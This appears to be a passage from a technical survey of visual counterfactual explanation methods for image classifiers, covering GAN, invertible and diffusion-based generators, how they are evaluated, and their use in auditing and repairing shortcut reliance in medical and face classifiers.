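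Other GAN methods skip the search. GANterfactual trains a network to translate images of one class into another, such as healthy X-rays into diseased ones. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) also leaves out the classifier. It uses the GAN StyleGAN2 to separate what two sets of images have in common from what distinguishes them, then swaps only the distinguishing part. He and Gori consider it an advantage that the classifier's shortcuts have less influence on the result. For an audit this is a drawback, because the images show which features are informative rather than which ones the classifier relies on.

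### Invertible networks

An ordinary classifier discards information at every layer, so many images lead to the same internal features. An invertible network h keeps all of it, and running the network backwards recovers the exact image from its features z = h(x). If the score is linear in those features, S = w·z + b, then adding a multiple of the weight vector w changes it by a known amount:

S(z + αw) = S(z) + α‖w‖²

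The score reaches zero, the usual boundary for such a score, when α = −S(z)/‖w‖². Running the network backwards then gives the counterfactual without a search. The toy classifier has features o and t, and below its ceiling its score is S = o + t − 0.5, so w = (1, 1). Starting from o = t = 1, S is 1.5 and ‖w‖² is 2, so α is −0.75 and the counterfactual is again o = t = 0.25.

ECINN, the method of Hvilshøj and colleagues, works almost like this. Their network assigns an image to the class whose mean μ is nearest to z, which makes the boundary between classes p and q linear, with weight vector μ_q − μ_p. In place of this vector they use Δ, the difference between the average features of training images that the network puts in class q and in class p. The counterfactual is

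x′ = h⁻¹( h(x) + αΔ )

Each image gets two counterfactuals. The first makes the smallest change along the chosen direction that reaches the classifier's decision boundary. The second goes well past the boundary, because an image halfway between a cat and a dog may have ears that look like neither animal's.

Each counterfactual takes one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas a rival method allowed up to a thousand runs of the classifier by default. The method works only if the classifier is invertible, so an auditor can't use it on an ordinary one. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between how well invertible networks classify and how good their images look.

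### Diffusion models guided by the classifier

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. To train one, developers add Gaussian noise ε to real images in many small steps. After k steps, the image is

x_k = √ᾱ_k · x + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε

where ᾱ_k falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as k increases. The network learns to predict the noise in x_k. It can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a realistic picture appears.

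DiME, the first counterfactual method to use a diffusion model, starts from the original image with some noise added, typically 60 steps out of 200. Fine details disappear at this level but the overall layout survives. The model then removes the noise while the classifier steers:

x_{k−1} ~ N( μ(x_k) − Σ(x_k) ∇L, Σ(x_k) )

Each step samples the next image from a Gaussian distribution. Without the ∇L term, the mean of this distribution would be μ, the diffusion model's prediction of a slightly less noisy image. The loss L is low when the classifier assigns the target class a high probability and the image resembles the original, so subtracting its gradient shifts each step towards a counterfactual. The variance Σ scales both this shift and the random part of the step.

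Bayes' rule gives the reason for combining the two models:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The first term on the right, which the diffusion model supplies, points towards images that look real. The second points towards images that the classifier assigns to class y, and is the only one of the two that an adversarial search uses.

DiME's loss has three parts. One measures how far the classifier's prediction is from the target class, and the other two measure how far the image is from the original, in overall appearance and pixel by pixel. DiME raises the weight on the first part from 8 to 10 to 15 until the prediction flips. The loss has the same form as the objective of Wachter and colleagues, with this weight as λ.

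### Classifying a noisy image

The update requires the classifier's gradient at x_k, but x_k is noisy and the classifier was trained on clean images, so its output there may be meaningless. Developers can train a second classifier on noisy images to steer the generation, but the counterfactuals then depend partly on a classifier other than the one being audited.

At every step, DiME removes all the remaining noise, runs the classifier on the clean result, and goes back to the noisy image to take the next step. Sixty steps therefore require 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 rounds of noise removal, consistent with the roughly 1,800 that Oueslati and colleagues report.

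A later version, FastDiME, estimates the clean image in one step. If ε̂ is the noise that the network predicts, rearranging the formula for x_k gives

x̂ = ( x_k − √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε̂ ) / √ᾱ_k

A one-step estimate takes much less computation, but it is rough when there is a lot of noise. Guo and colleagues tested one-step estimates in DiME on photographs of faces, where the task was to change whether a classifier detected a smile. The original DiME flipped 97.2% of predictions, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 3.17. With one-step estimates, the flip rate fell to 55.2% and the FID rose to 95.76, meaning the images were much less realistic. Making the guidance eight times stronger raised the flip rate to 100%, but with visible artefacts and an FID of 15.94.

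Another method, DVCE, keeps to a single pass of noise removal and stabilises the classifier's gradient by adjusting its direction.

### Masks and fixed noise

MaskDiME addresses this by limiting where the strong guidance can act. At each step, it finds the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest (the top 5% for smiles, 10% for most other tasks) and updates only those. It replaces the rest with the original image, plus the right amount of noise for that step. A second, smaller mask controls which changes appear in the clean estimate that goes to the classifier. With both masks, the flip rate stayed at 100% and the FID dropped to 0.71. MaskDiME was also over 30 times faster than DiME.

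An earlier method, ACE, makes a first counterfactual without a mask, then repeats the process inside a fixed mask of the regions that changed most. MaskDiME recalculates its masks at every step, which should help with saturation. The gradient for a tag may be close to zero while the object is at full strength but can rise as the object fades, so a mask fixed at the start might never include the tag. However, Guo and colleagues warn that noisy gradients can misplace the masks when there are many classes.

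*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works at a single noise level instead of stepping through several. It mixes the original image with noise once, using 60% image and 40% noise, and then updates the mixture up to 15 times. After each update, a generative model called Pixel Mean Flow predicts the clean image directly, and the classifier scores it. Once a pixel enters the mask, it stays editable, so an edit such as adding a smile isn't interrupted partway. The process ends when the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 0.85.

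With 20% noise, only 87.3% of predictions flipped, because too little of the image could change. With 80% noise, 99.9% flipped, but the FID rose from 1.98 to 12.6. Stopping as soon as the prediction flipped also lowered the FID, which was 3.47 without early stopping, because later updates only move the image further from the original.

FiRe made 1,000 counterfactual faces in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. The 6.37 minutes exclude training a Pixel Mean Flow model for each dataset, which took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours on four processors.

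### Steering with concepts or text

The guidance can also come from named concepts. Oueslati and colleagues build a layer into the middle of the diffusion network that predicts attributes such as "smiling" or "young". The user switches an attribute on or off, and the network removes noise as if the new value were true. To strengthen the effect, it predicts the noise twice, once with the edited concepts c′ and once with the concepts it inferred for itself, and extrapolates:

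ε̂ = (1 + g) · ε̂(x_k, edited c′) − g · ε̂(x_k, inferred)

The method sets g to 3. It uses a separate classifier only to produce a mask, and keeps the image close to the original outside that mask. On faces, it flipped 97.9% of predictions, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE, but it changed the pixels by 31% less on average.

The concept layer also learns which attributes go together. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to photographs of women, a rare combination in the training data, the version of DVCE they tested flipped the "beard" prediction in 74.8% of cases and their own method in 1.3%. They regard their method's low rate as a strength, because the beards DVCE added looked pasted on. An auditor might disagree, because a tag without the object is also a rare combination, and it most clearly exposes the toy classifier's shortcut.

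Text-guided methods start from models that generate pictures from written descriptions. TIME, for example, changes the numerical codes that represent the description. Like LIME, it doesn't need the classifier's gradient, but it seems less reliable than gradient-based methods. Guo and colleagues collected results for a classifier that decides whether a car should slow down. TIME flipped 81.8% of its predictions, while ACE, a gradient-based method, flipped 99.9%.

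### Editing the features of a foundation model

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data, whose features other developers reuse. CLIP, trained on images and their captions, is a common choice. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, edit these features directly with a method called DiDAE. The foundation model turns the image into features z. A dictionary lists directions v_j along which z can be edited, each ideally matching one concept, such as blond hair. A diffusion model then turns the edited features back into an image, using a separate code that records the original's pose, layout and texture.

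To explain a particular classifier, they first fit a linear approximation to it, P(z) = w·z + b. Moving z a distance δ along v_j changes P by δ(w·v_j), so the step that would land exactly on the boundary is

δ* = −P(z) / (w·v_j)

DiDAE uses this formula only to predict whether an edit will flip the classifier's prediction. The edit sets the concept to its highest or lowest value in a set of real images, to avoid features that no real image has.

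Changing one concept at a time can be more informative than finding the nearest counterfactual. For the toy image with o = 0.4 and t = 1, this method identifies the tag as the cause, since only removing the tag flips the prediction. When o and t are both at full strength, removing either concept alone doesn't flip the prediction, so the method identifies no cause.

DiDAE makes about 14 counterfactual faces per second, while DiME and ACE make 0.02 to 0.03. On microscope images of tissue, DiDAE was slower than FastDiME, making 0.35 per second compared with 0.43. Its linear approximation of the classifier also makes many edits fail. In a test with a planted shortcut, a jet of water beside fireboats, 444 edits crossed the approximate boundary, but only 109 of the finished images changed the real classifier's prediction.

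### How good are the images?

Researchers usually judge counterfactuals on validity, proximity and plausibility. They measure validity by the flip rate. A common measure of proximity for faces is the similarity between a face-recognition network's features for the original and edited images, where 1 means identical. Another is the average number of facial attributes that changed. FID measures plausibility, but it gives misleadingly good scores to methods that edit only a small area, because most pixels in the edited images are the same as in the originals. Split FID reduces this problem by comparing edited versions of half the photographs with the unedited other half. For smiles, MaskDiME scores 0.71 on FID and 3.29 on split FID, where lower is better.

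The table combines results from Guo et al. and Zeng et al., many of which were first published in the papers that introduced the methods. The last column is for a classifier that distinguishes sorrel horses from zebras.

| Method | Flip rate, smiles | Face similarity | Attributes changed | Split FID | Flip rate, horses and zebras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 0.73 | 3.72 | 4.89 | 0% |
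| ACE | 97.6% | 0.87 | 2.94 | 3.97 | 47.0% |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 0.76 | 3.12 | 6.13 | 14.0% |
| RCSB | 99.8% | 0.91 | 2.24 | 4.79 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.91 | 2.78 | 3.29 | 99.7% |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.93 | 1.71 | 3.14 | not reported |

Faces are easy because the photographs are similar to one another and adding or removing a smile changes little of the image. Nearly every method succeeds on them, but DiME and FastDiME largely fail on images of horses and zebras.

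A high flip rate is also weak evidence of a good counterfactual, because adversarial examples flip predictions too. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, therefore use the non-adversarial flip rate. They train a second classifier from scratch to imitate the first, and count an edit only if it changes both classifiers' predictions to the target class. Invisible patterns that exploit one network's weights should fail this test.

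When Bender and colleagues applied the measure to a classifier of blond hair, DiME scored 19.5%, ACE 25.0% and FastDiME 8.4%, while DiDAE scored 58.9%. The task differs from the one in the table, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many of the flips in such tables may be adversarial. A high score can also mislead, because, as Bender and colleagues point out, a meaningless pattern can fool both classifiers. SCE, a slow gradient-based method, scored 96.5%, though many of its edits covered faces with masks and odd textures.

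### Counterfactuals without a generative model

A generative model keeps the search away from adversarial noise but makes the result harder to interpret. If a counterfactual chest X-ray shows a larger heart, the classifier may rely on heart size, or the generator may have learned that the disease and a large heart occur together. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to explaining one black box with another. Their method changes a scan that the classifier labels healthy into one it labels diseased, using only the classifier and a collection of scans already labelled diseased by it.

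In advance, a tool called ReX finds the pixels that matter in each diseased scan. It hides parts of the scan in many combinations and looks for a minimal set of pixels that is enough, by itself, to keep the prediction. A stricter version, which Kelly and colleagues call a complete explanation, also requires that hiding those pixels changes the prediction. The counterfactual then takes five steps:

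1. Find the diseased scan closest to the healthy one.
2. List the brightness values of its important pixels, in order and without repeats.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, centred where the important pixels were.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, run the classifier, and repeat until the prediction flips or the image has changed too much. In the second case, try a larger rectangle.
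5. Smooth the edges of the patch.

There is no randomness, and a doctor can choose the location to test a particular part of the anatomy.

Kelly and colleagues count a counterfactual as successful only if it flips the prediction and stays within a set distance of the original. One distance they use is LPIPS, which tracks human judgements of how similar two images are. On 560 brain scans, the version with complete explanations succeeded 85% of the time within an LPIPS distance of 0.25. On 277 photographs of skin lesions, it succeeded 67% of the time within 0.48. At short distances, this version did better than a GAN and a diffusion model. On the skin photographs, both did better than it at longer distances, but often by changing most of the picture. The GAN's counterfactuals also looked suspiciously alike, as if it had learned one transformation and applied it to every scan.

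The comparison favours a method that edits only a small patch of the image. The patches also don't have to look like disease. Kelly and colleagues consider this a strength, because an audit should reveal whether a small, medically meaningless change can produce a diagnosis of disease. But the classifier might be responding to the unnatural patch, as classifiers do to LIME's grey fill, rather than to anything it relies on in real scans.

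The list of brightness values also leaves out how the pixels were arranged, so the method can transfer a tumour's brightness but not its shape or texture. A shortcut could also be hard to spot, because if the important pixels in a diseased scan include both a tumour and a hospital tag, the rectangle is centred on their median position, which may fall on neither.

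## Using edited images to find and measure reliance

An auditor can use edited images to find features the classifier might rely on, then test whether it does rely on them. To find candidates, the auditor generates counterfactuals without choosing a feature in advance and lists what changed. To test a candidate, the auditor makes the same targeted edit to many images and measures how much the score changes and how often the prediction flips.

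Counterfactual images and targeted edits can't replace each other. A counterfactual often changes several features at once, and the classifier may have responded to only one. How often a feature changes across counterfactuals also depends on how easily the generator can change it, so this frequency is a poor measure of how much the feature matters. A targeted edit avoids both problems but can only test a feature that someone has already named.

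### Estimating the effect of one feature

Let x_i be one of n untagged images and x_i^tag the same image with a tag added. Classifiers also respond to editing as such, as they do to LIME's grey fill, so the auditor needs a third version, x_i^sham, with a meaningless edit of equal size somewhere else. A blank patch with the same area and contrast as the tag would do. The average effect of the tag on the score, beyond the effect of the sham edit, is

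(1/n) Σ [ f(x_i^tag) − f(x_i) ] − (1/n) Σ [ f(x_i^sham) − f(x_i) ] = (1/n) Σ [ f(x_i^tag) − f(x_i^sham) ]

The unedited image cancels out, except when the auditor is counting flips. A flip is a change from the unedited prediction, so the auditor subtracts one flip rate from the other.

Here is an invented example. Adding a tag flips the prediction for 130 of 200 images (65%), and a sham edit flips 10 (5%). The difference is 60 percentage points. The uncertainty depends on how many images flip under one edit but not the other. In the worst case the two sets don't overlap, which makes 140 such images, and the standard error is

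√(140 − 120²/200) / 200 = 0.041

The 95% interval then runs from about 52 to 68 percentage points. If 150 of the 200 images started negative and every flip was to positive, Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score would be 130/150, or 0.87, just above their threshold for a shortcut classifier.

The auditor should also remove the tag from images that came with one. Suppose erasing real tags from another 200 images flips 12 predictions and a sham edit again flips 10. This result and the earlier one can both be right, because the tag may rarely decide the prediction when the object is also in view, as with the toy classifier. The removal result alone would suggest that the classifier ignores the tag.

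Score changes in opposite directions cancel in an average, so some researchers average their absolute values instead. Even a harmless edit then has a positive average effect, which makes the sham comparison more important.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In an early audit of COVID-19 classifiers, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) first looked for features a classifier might rely on, then tested them by editing images, with sham edits as controls. They copied the design of several published classifiers, whose positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. The positives came from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negatives from the NIH's collection of 112,120. Their classifier lost half its performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain.

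To find what the classifier relied on, they used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, and a GAN that translated negative X-rays into positive ones and back. The Expected Gradients maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the image edges, the shoulders, and the laterality markers (the letters that show which side is the patient's left or right). The GAN altered the markers, the image borders and the density of the lungs, so the two methods largely agreed.

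The maps could only highlight the lungs, whereas the GAN's images also showed the kind of change, because the GAN made the lungs more opaque to create a positive X-ray. However, this GAN learned from the two sets of X-rays without using the classifier, so its edits reveal features that distinguish the two sets, not necessarily those the classifier relies on. The classifier's prediction reliably changed on the translated images. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that the GAN had altered most of the features the classifier used, but the result shows only that all the changes together were enough to change the prediction.

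They then swapped the laterality markers between a positive X-ray and a negative one. This raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. As a sham edit, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Their p-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and that four raised the negative image's score more than the marker swap did. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative X-ray also raised its log odds by 6.57.

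This is a good control, but those figures come from one pair of X-rays and one other image. A thousand sham edits to the same X-ray show that the marker mattered more there than other patches did, but the auditor needs many images to find out how often it would matter across a hospital's X-rays. Most random patches also lack the sharp edges of a letter, so scrambling the marker would have been a stricter sham edit.

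### Skin lesions

A later audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), used far more images to examine five melanoma classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps. For each photograph, a generative model trained with the classifier made one counterfactual that the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant. Comparing the two counterfactuals with each other, rather than with the original, cancels out any alteration the generator makes to every image.

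Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs, which included thousands of images, in random order and without knowing which classifier they came from or which image was which. They recorded each attribute that differed. The most common difference was a darker lesion, which dermatologists also associate with melanoma. But the pairs also differed in the surrounding skin, including its hair, grooves and brown spots, and sometimes in an overall pink tint.

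DeGrave and colleagues suspect that attribution maps would have missed most of these attributes, because many of the attributes overlap or cover the whole image. This is plausible, since maps do badly with planted blur and brightness, but it isn't a measured result.

To confirm this, the researchers changed the colour of 20,260 photographs and ran all five classifiers on them. Pinker photographs looked more benign to DeepDerm and more malignant to Scanoma, as the counterfactuals had suggested. But how often the tint appeared in a classifier's counterfactuals did not predict which classifier it would affect most. The dermatologists had noted a pinker background most often for a third classifier, SIIM-ISIC (42% of its pairs), while the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose output fell by as much as 0.17.

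Colour was easy to edit, but no reliable tool could add or remove most of the other attributes, such as an irregular pigment network, without altering something else. The researchers had trained the generator to change only what affected the classifier's output, which is some evidence that the classifier relies on the other listed attributes. But a pair of images that differs in hair, skin grooves and pigmentation at once can't show how much each contributed to the change in output.

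### Removing objects from photographs

Targeted edits can test thousands of candidate features if someone has already labelled them. COCO, a standard photograph collection, includes outlines of the objects in its images. Plumb and colleagues, who found that a classifier relied on people to detect tennis rackets, tested about 2,700 pairs of objects that appeared together in at least 25 training photographs. They covered one object in each pair and checked whether the prediction for the other changed. For 29 pairs, the prediction changed at least 40% of the time.

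Some of the 29 pairs are unsurprising, such as forks and dining tables. Others could not have been found by looking for correlations in the data. Sheep were no more common in photographs of birds than elsewhere, yet covering the sheep often changed the prediction for "bird". Cats and ties were also among the 29, although cats were much rarer in photographs with ties than in those without.

A classifier can also make little use of a strong correlation in its training data. In a separate experiment, Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers on 13 pairs of objects, gradually increasing the correlation between the objects in each pair. For five pairs, accuracy on balanced photographs hardly fell even when the correlation was nearly perfect, so those classifiers relied little on the second object. An auditor who inspects only the training data will therefore miss some shortcuts and suspect features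 that the classifier does not use.

They also give an example in which edits showed that an attribution map was misleading. In one photograph of a tennis player, a plain gradient map suggested that the person didn't matter. But the classifier missed the racket when the person was covered, and still predicted "tennis racket" when the racket itself was covered.

A sham edit that puts a grey box over an equal area of background would show how many of the flips the boxes themselves caused. The search also used only removal, so it would have found little for the toy classifier.

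### Edits chosen by text

Labelled outlines are rare, but text can replace them. In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, the user types a list of attributes, such as "bangs" or "lipstick", and the system uses CLIP to find a direction in a GAN's latent space for each one. It then searches along that direction for the edit strength that most damages the prediction, with a penalty for changing the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect. An attribute's sensitivity is the resulting change in probability, averaged over many generated images.

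The researchers tested the system by planting shortcuts, and it detected them. In one case, they trained an age classifier on photographs in which nearly all the young people had bangs and nearly all the others did not. The system ranked bangs as the attribute to which the classifier was most sensitive.

The scores are better for ranking attributes than for measuring reliance. The search picks the most damaging edit strength for every attribute, which raises all the scores, and the system then normalises them, which hides their absolute size. Some attribute would therefore rank first even if the classifier had no serious shortcut. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a GAN trained on labelled attributes, bangs still ranked first but the other attributes scored lower. They think this is because the second GAN made cleaner edits, so some of the original scores were probably due to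 unintended changes. Adding a few attributes that should be irrelevant would give the user a baseline for comparison.

In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) also automated the choice of edits. One model writes a caption for a photograph, and a language model changes one thing in the caption other than the object to be recognised, such as the background or an adjective. A diffusion model then edits the photograph to match. The researchers tested four classifiers on 15 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One was CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies a photograph by comparing it with the names of the labels.

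| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Regenerated without a change | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| One random word changed | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| LANCE edit | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

The second row controls for traces left by the generator, and it shows almost no loss. But regenerating a photograph alters it much less than replacing its background does, so this row isn't a full sham edit.

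Some of the loss in the last row is also legitimate, because the original label no longer fits every edited photograph. Fifteen people checked 50 of the photographs and judged that the label still fitted 95% of them. If ConvNeXt's only change had been to stop giving the label to the other 5%, its accuracy would have dropped by about four points, which is its entire loss. The same calculation accounts for less than three of CLIP's eight points. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 photographs, but they suggest that the evidence of reliance on context is much stronger for CLIP than for ConvNeXt.

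The individual edits are more useful for an audit than the averages. For example, ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the same sled pulled by schnauzers. Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar edits within each class to find such patterns, including a sensitivity to background colour in photographs of howler monkeys. Each pattern suggests a feature the model may rely on, which the auditor can then test with a targeted edit.

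### Using one classifier to examine another

Someone has to look at counterfactuals to see what changed, which is slow. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, gave part of this job to other classifiers. They took 40 classifiers of facial attributes, made counterfactuals that lowered one classifier's score, and ran the others on the same images. Their measure is

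relative change = (change in the other classifier's score) / (change in the first classifier's score)

A value near 1 means that the two scores fell together, and 0 means that the second didn't respond.

The results, averaged over 400 images per attribute, differed from the correlations in the data. "Male" and "big nose" often went together in the labels, but the relative change between them was low, so the classifier apparently didn't use the correlation. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly related in the labels but had a high relative change.

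To check the method, Cohen and colleagues built a classifier with a known fault by adding 0.3 times the score for arched eyebrows to the score for smiling. On an example image, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This confirms that the method can detect a planted dependence, but 0.97 is not the eyebrows' share of the score. If the eyebrow score fell by 0.97 for each unit the combined score fell, it contributed 0.3 × 0.97, or about 29%, of the fall, and smiling contributed the rest.

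The second classifier may also have shortcuts. If the eyebrow classifier partly responds to make-up, a counterfactual that removes make-up will seem to have changed the eyebrows. A high relative change is therefore a reason to look at the images, or to edit the eyebrows alone.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, in *DiG-IN*, instead searched for images on which two classifiers disagree. Their method adjusts the inputs of a diffusion model to make

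p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

as large as possible, where p_f and p_g are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to label y. They compared CLIP with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet and found errors that come from the wording of the labels. CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon", often with a probability close to 1.

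Augustin and colleagues then searched a large collection of web images for similar pictures. CLIP made the same mistakes on these, including two photographs of waffles that it labelled "waffle iron" with a probability of 1.00. Because these pictures were not edited, the generator cannot have caused the mistakes. The examples were selected, however, so they don't show how often CLIP makes these mistakes on real photographs.

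The comparison can also miss a shortcut that both classifiers use. If both rely on the same tag, adding it raises both probabilities, and the difference barely changes. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may well share a shortcut, so a useful comparison needs one classifier that is unlikely to have it.

### Confirming a finding by repair

If a classifier relies on a shortcut, training it on images that break the link between the shortcut and the label should change how it behaves on unedited photographs. Plumb and colleagues tested this by adding edited images to the training set. Where they could, they added equal numbers of edited images with and without the main object, so that the classifier would not learn to associate grey boxes with a label.

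The repair worked best on a classifier that told runways from streets. Before retraining, covering the aeroplanes changed its prediction for 50.7% of runway photographs. Retraining raised its average precision (a measure of how well it ranks images) from 48.9 to 83.2 on a balanced test, in which aeroplanes were no help. On the original test, average precision fell only from 95.0 to 92.8. The repair was much less effective on the 29 pairs of objects, where average precision on the balanced test rose from 46.2 to 47.3. A small gain like this doesn't rule out a shortcut, since the retraining may have failed to remove it.

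That approach requires someone to name the shortcut first. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, requires only someone who can recognise the class:

1. Generate a counterfactual for each training image.
2. Show the original and the counterfactual to a teacher, who judges whether the edit changed the real evidence for the class.
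3. If it did, discard the counterfactual. If it didn't, add it to the training data with the original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

Suppose the toy classifier receives an image with neither object nor tag, and the counterfactual adds a tag. The classifier predicts "positive", but the teacher sees no object and keeps the label "negative". This adds a tagged image without the object, a combination the training data lacked. The method works only if the counterfactual changes the tag alone. The nearest counterfactual for the same image adds a little of both the object and the tag, and the teacher would struggle to label it. CFKD therefore uses SCE, a generator designed to change one feature at a time and to try a different feature on each attempt.

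The tests used five collections of images, each with a different shortcut, and measured average group accuracy. This is the average of a classifier's accuracies on four groups of test images, divided by label and by whether the shortcut is present. A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores 50%.

| Method | Square | Smiling (copyright tag) | Blond hair (sex) | Cancer in tissue (hospital) | Ovarian follicles (size) |
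|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Random diffusion edits | 54.9% | 63.1% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| DFR | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

DFR retrains the last layer on an equal number of images from each group. RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to the direction that represents the shortcut in its internal features. Both received correct labels for the shortcut, while CFKD received none.

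CFKD had a different advantage in these tests, because its teacher was usually another network trained on data without the shortcut, which a developer with a real problem would not have. Bender and colleagues also tried a human teacher, who improved the classifier too, but only on the simple images of squares and with a weaker correlation. A teacher who answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing. This shows that the answers matter, though random answers also put wrong labels into the training data. The row for random diffusion edits is a fairer control for the effect of extra images, and CFKD did better on all five collections.

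Before the repair, the generator turned "not smiling" into "smiling" by altering the copyright tag, and afterwards it altered the mouth instead. This change in the counterfactuals is good evidence that the classifier had relied on the tag. The size of the accuracy gain is harder to interpret. CFKD also helped when the tag was unrelated to the label, so the teacher must have corrected something besides reliance on the tag.

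Whether an audit finds a feature can depend on which generator edits the images. With ACE in place of SCE, CFKD reached 79.4% on the smiling faces but stayed at its starting 51.1% on the squares. Bender and colleagues note that some generators favour features that cover few pixels, and a tag covers far fewer than a background. An auditor using only ACE could have found the tag but missed the background, which was almost all that the squares classifier relied on.

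In a 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repair methods and found it the most consistently effective. They tested the methods on synthetic and real images, with very little training data. The shortcuts included a person's sex and a colour cast, and the validation images contained the same shortcut as the training images. They ran the methods that need shortcut labels twice, once with correct labels and once with labels from SpRAy, the tool that clusters attribution maps. SpRAy worked poorly on complex features and on very rare combinations of label and shortcut. Those combinations were also so scarce in the validation images that settings could not be chosen reliably for any of the methods.

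Bender is the first author of the 2025 work on CFKD and Delzer is a co-author, so the study is not an independent check on the method. They note that existing independent benchmarks, some of which found that ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods, don't yet include CFKD or RR-ClArC. In their own comparison, they consider one shortcut at a time and treat it as either present or absent. They also warn that CFKD could need too many counterfactuals to be practical with many classes, since each counterfactual covers the change from one class to one other.

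## When counterfactual images mislead

A counterfactual image can flip the prediction and still give the wrong idea of what the classifier relies on. The score may have changed because of an invisible edit rather than the one a person notices. If the generator can't draw the feature that matters, no counterfactual will show it. Auditors can test for most of these errors, but no single test catches them all.

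### Edits that exploit one network's weights

Using a generative model to limit the search to realistic images only partly keeps it away from adversarial noise. Delzer and Bender note that adversarial examples also exist among realistic images, in places where the classifier happens to make a local error.

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) measured what share of the counterfactual images that flipped a classifier's prediction also flipped the prediction of a separately trained copy. One classifier detected smiles in ordinary photographs. Another learned from faces in which a copyright tag tended to appear with smiles.

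| Method | Ordinary faces: flip rate | Flips that carried over to the copy | Tagged faces: flip rate | Flips that carried over to the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| DiME | 100% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 100% | 78.0% | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 94.0% | 100% |

Multiplying DiME's two figures for the tagged faces shows that only about 11% of the photographs produced a flip that carried over, so the method was less successful than it first appears. The three older methods did well on the ordinary classifier but badly on the one with a shortcut, which is the one an auditor would want to examine. A good result on smiles is therefore weak evidence that a method can find shortcuts.

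SCE, which Bender and colleagues developed, changes an image by following the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier until the original classifier's prediction flips. On simple images of squares, SCE flipped only 2% of predictions without the smoothing. When SCE ran without the diffusion model that filters the gradient, only 41.4% of its flips carried over, compared with 96.1% for the full method.

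The comparison favours SCE somewhat, because SCE searches with one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another. The test can also reject a good counterfactual. If the original classifier relies weakly on a feature and the test's imitation never learned to use it, an edit to that feature will flip only the original's prediction.

### True and false counterfactuals

When an edit changes a visible feature, Delzer and Bender call the counterfactual true or false depending on which feature changed. A true counterfactual changes the feature that really distinguishes the classes, so the new label fits the new image. A false counterfactual changes something else and leaves that feature alone. In their example, a classifier labels a photograph "not smiling", and the true counterfactual gives the person a smile, while the false one leaves the mouth as it was and makes a watermark in the corner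 more opaque.

A "false" counterfactual can still be an accurate explanation of the classifier. It is also more useful for an audit than a true one, since it suggests that the watermark can flip the prediction by itself. Finding a true counterfactual does not rule out reliance on the watermark, because an equally close false one may also exist. In the toy classifier, score = min(1, o + t), this happens for the image with o = 0.4 and t = 0.

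An adversarial edit is neither a true nor a false counterfactual, because it changes nothing that a person can name. In CFKD, the repair method that uses counterfactuals, the teacher judges only whether the edited image still belongs to the original class. A teacher who sees no difference will say yes, and the adversarial edit will count as false. An auditor who counts false counterfactuals should therefore remove adversarial edits first.

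| What the edit changed | Does an independent copy flip too? | Does the new label fit? | What the edit suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing a person can name | usually not | no | little about any feature |
| the watermark | yes | no | a shortcut |
| the mouth | yes | yes | reliance on the mouth, and nothing either way about the watermark |

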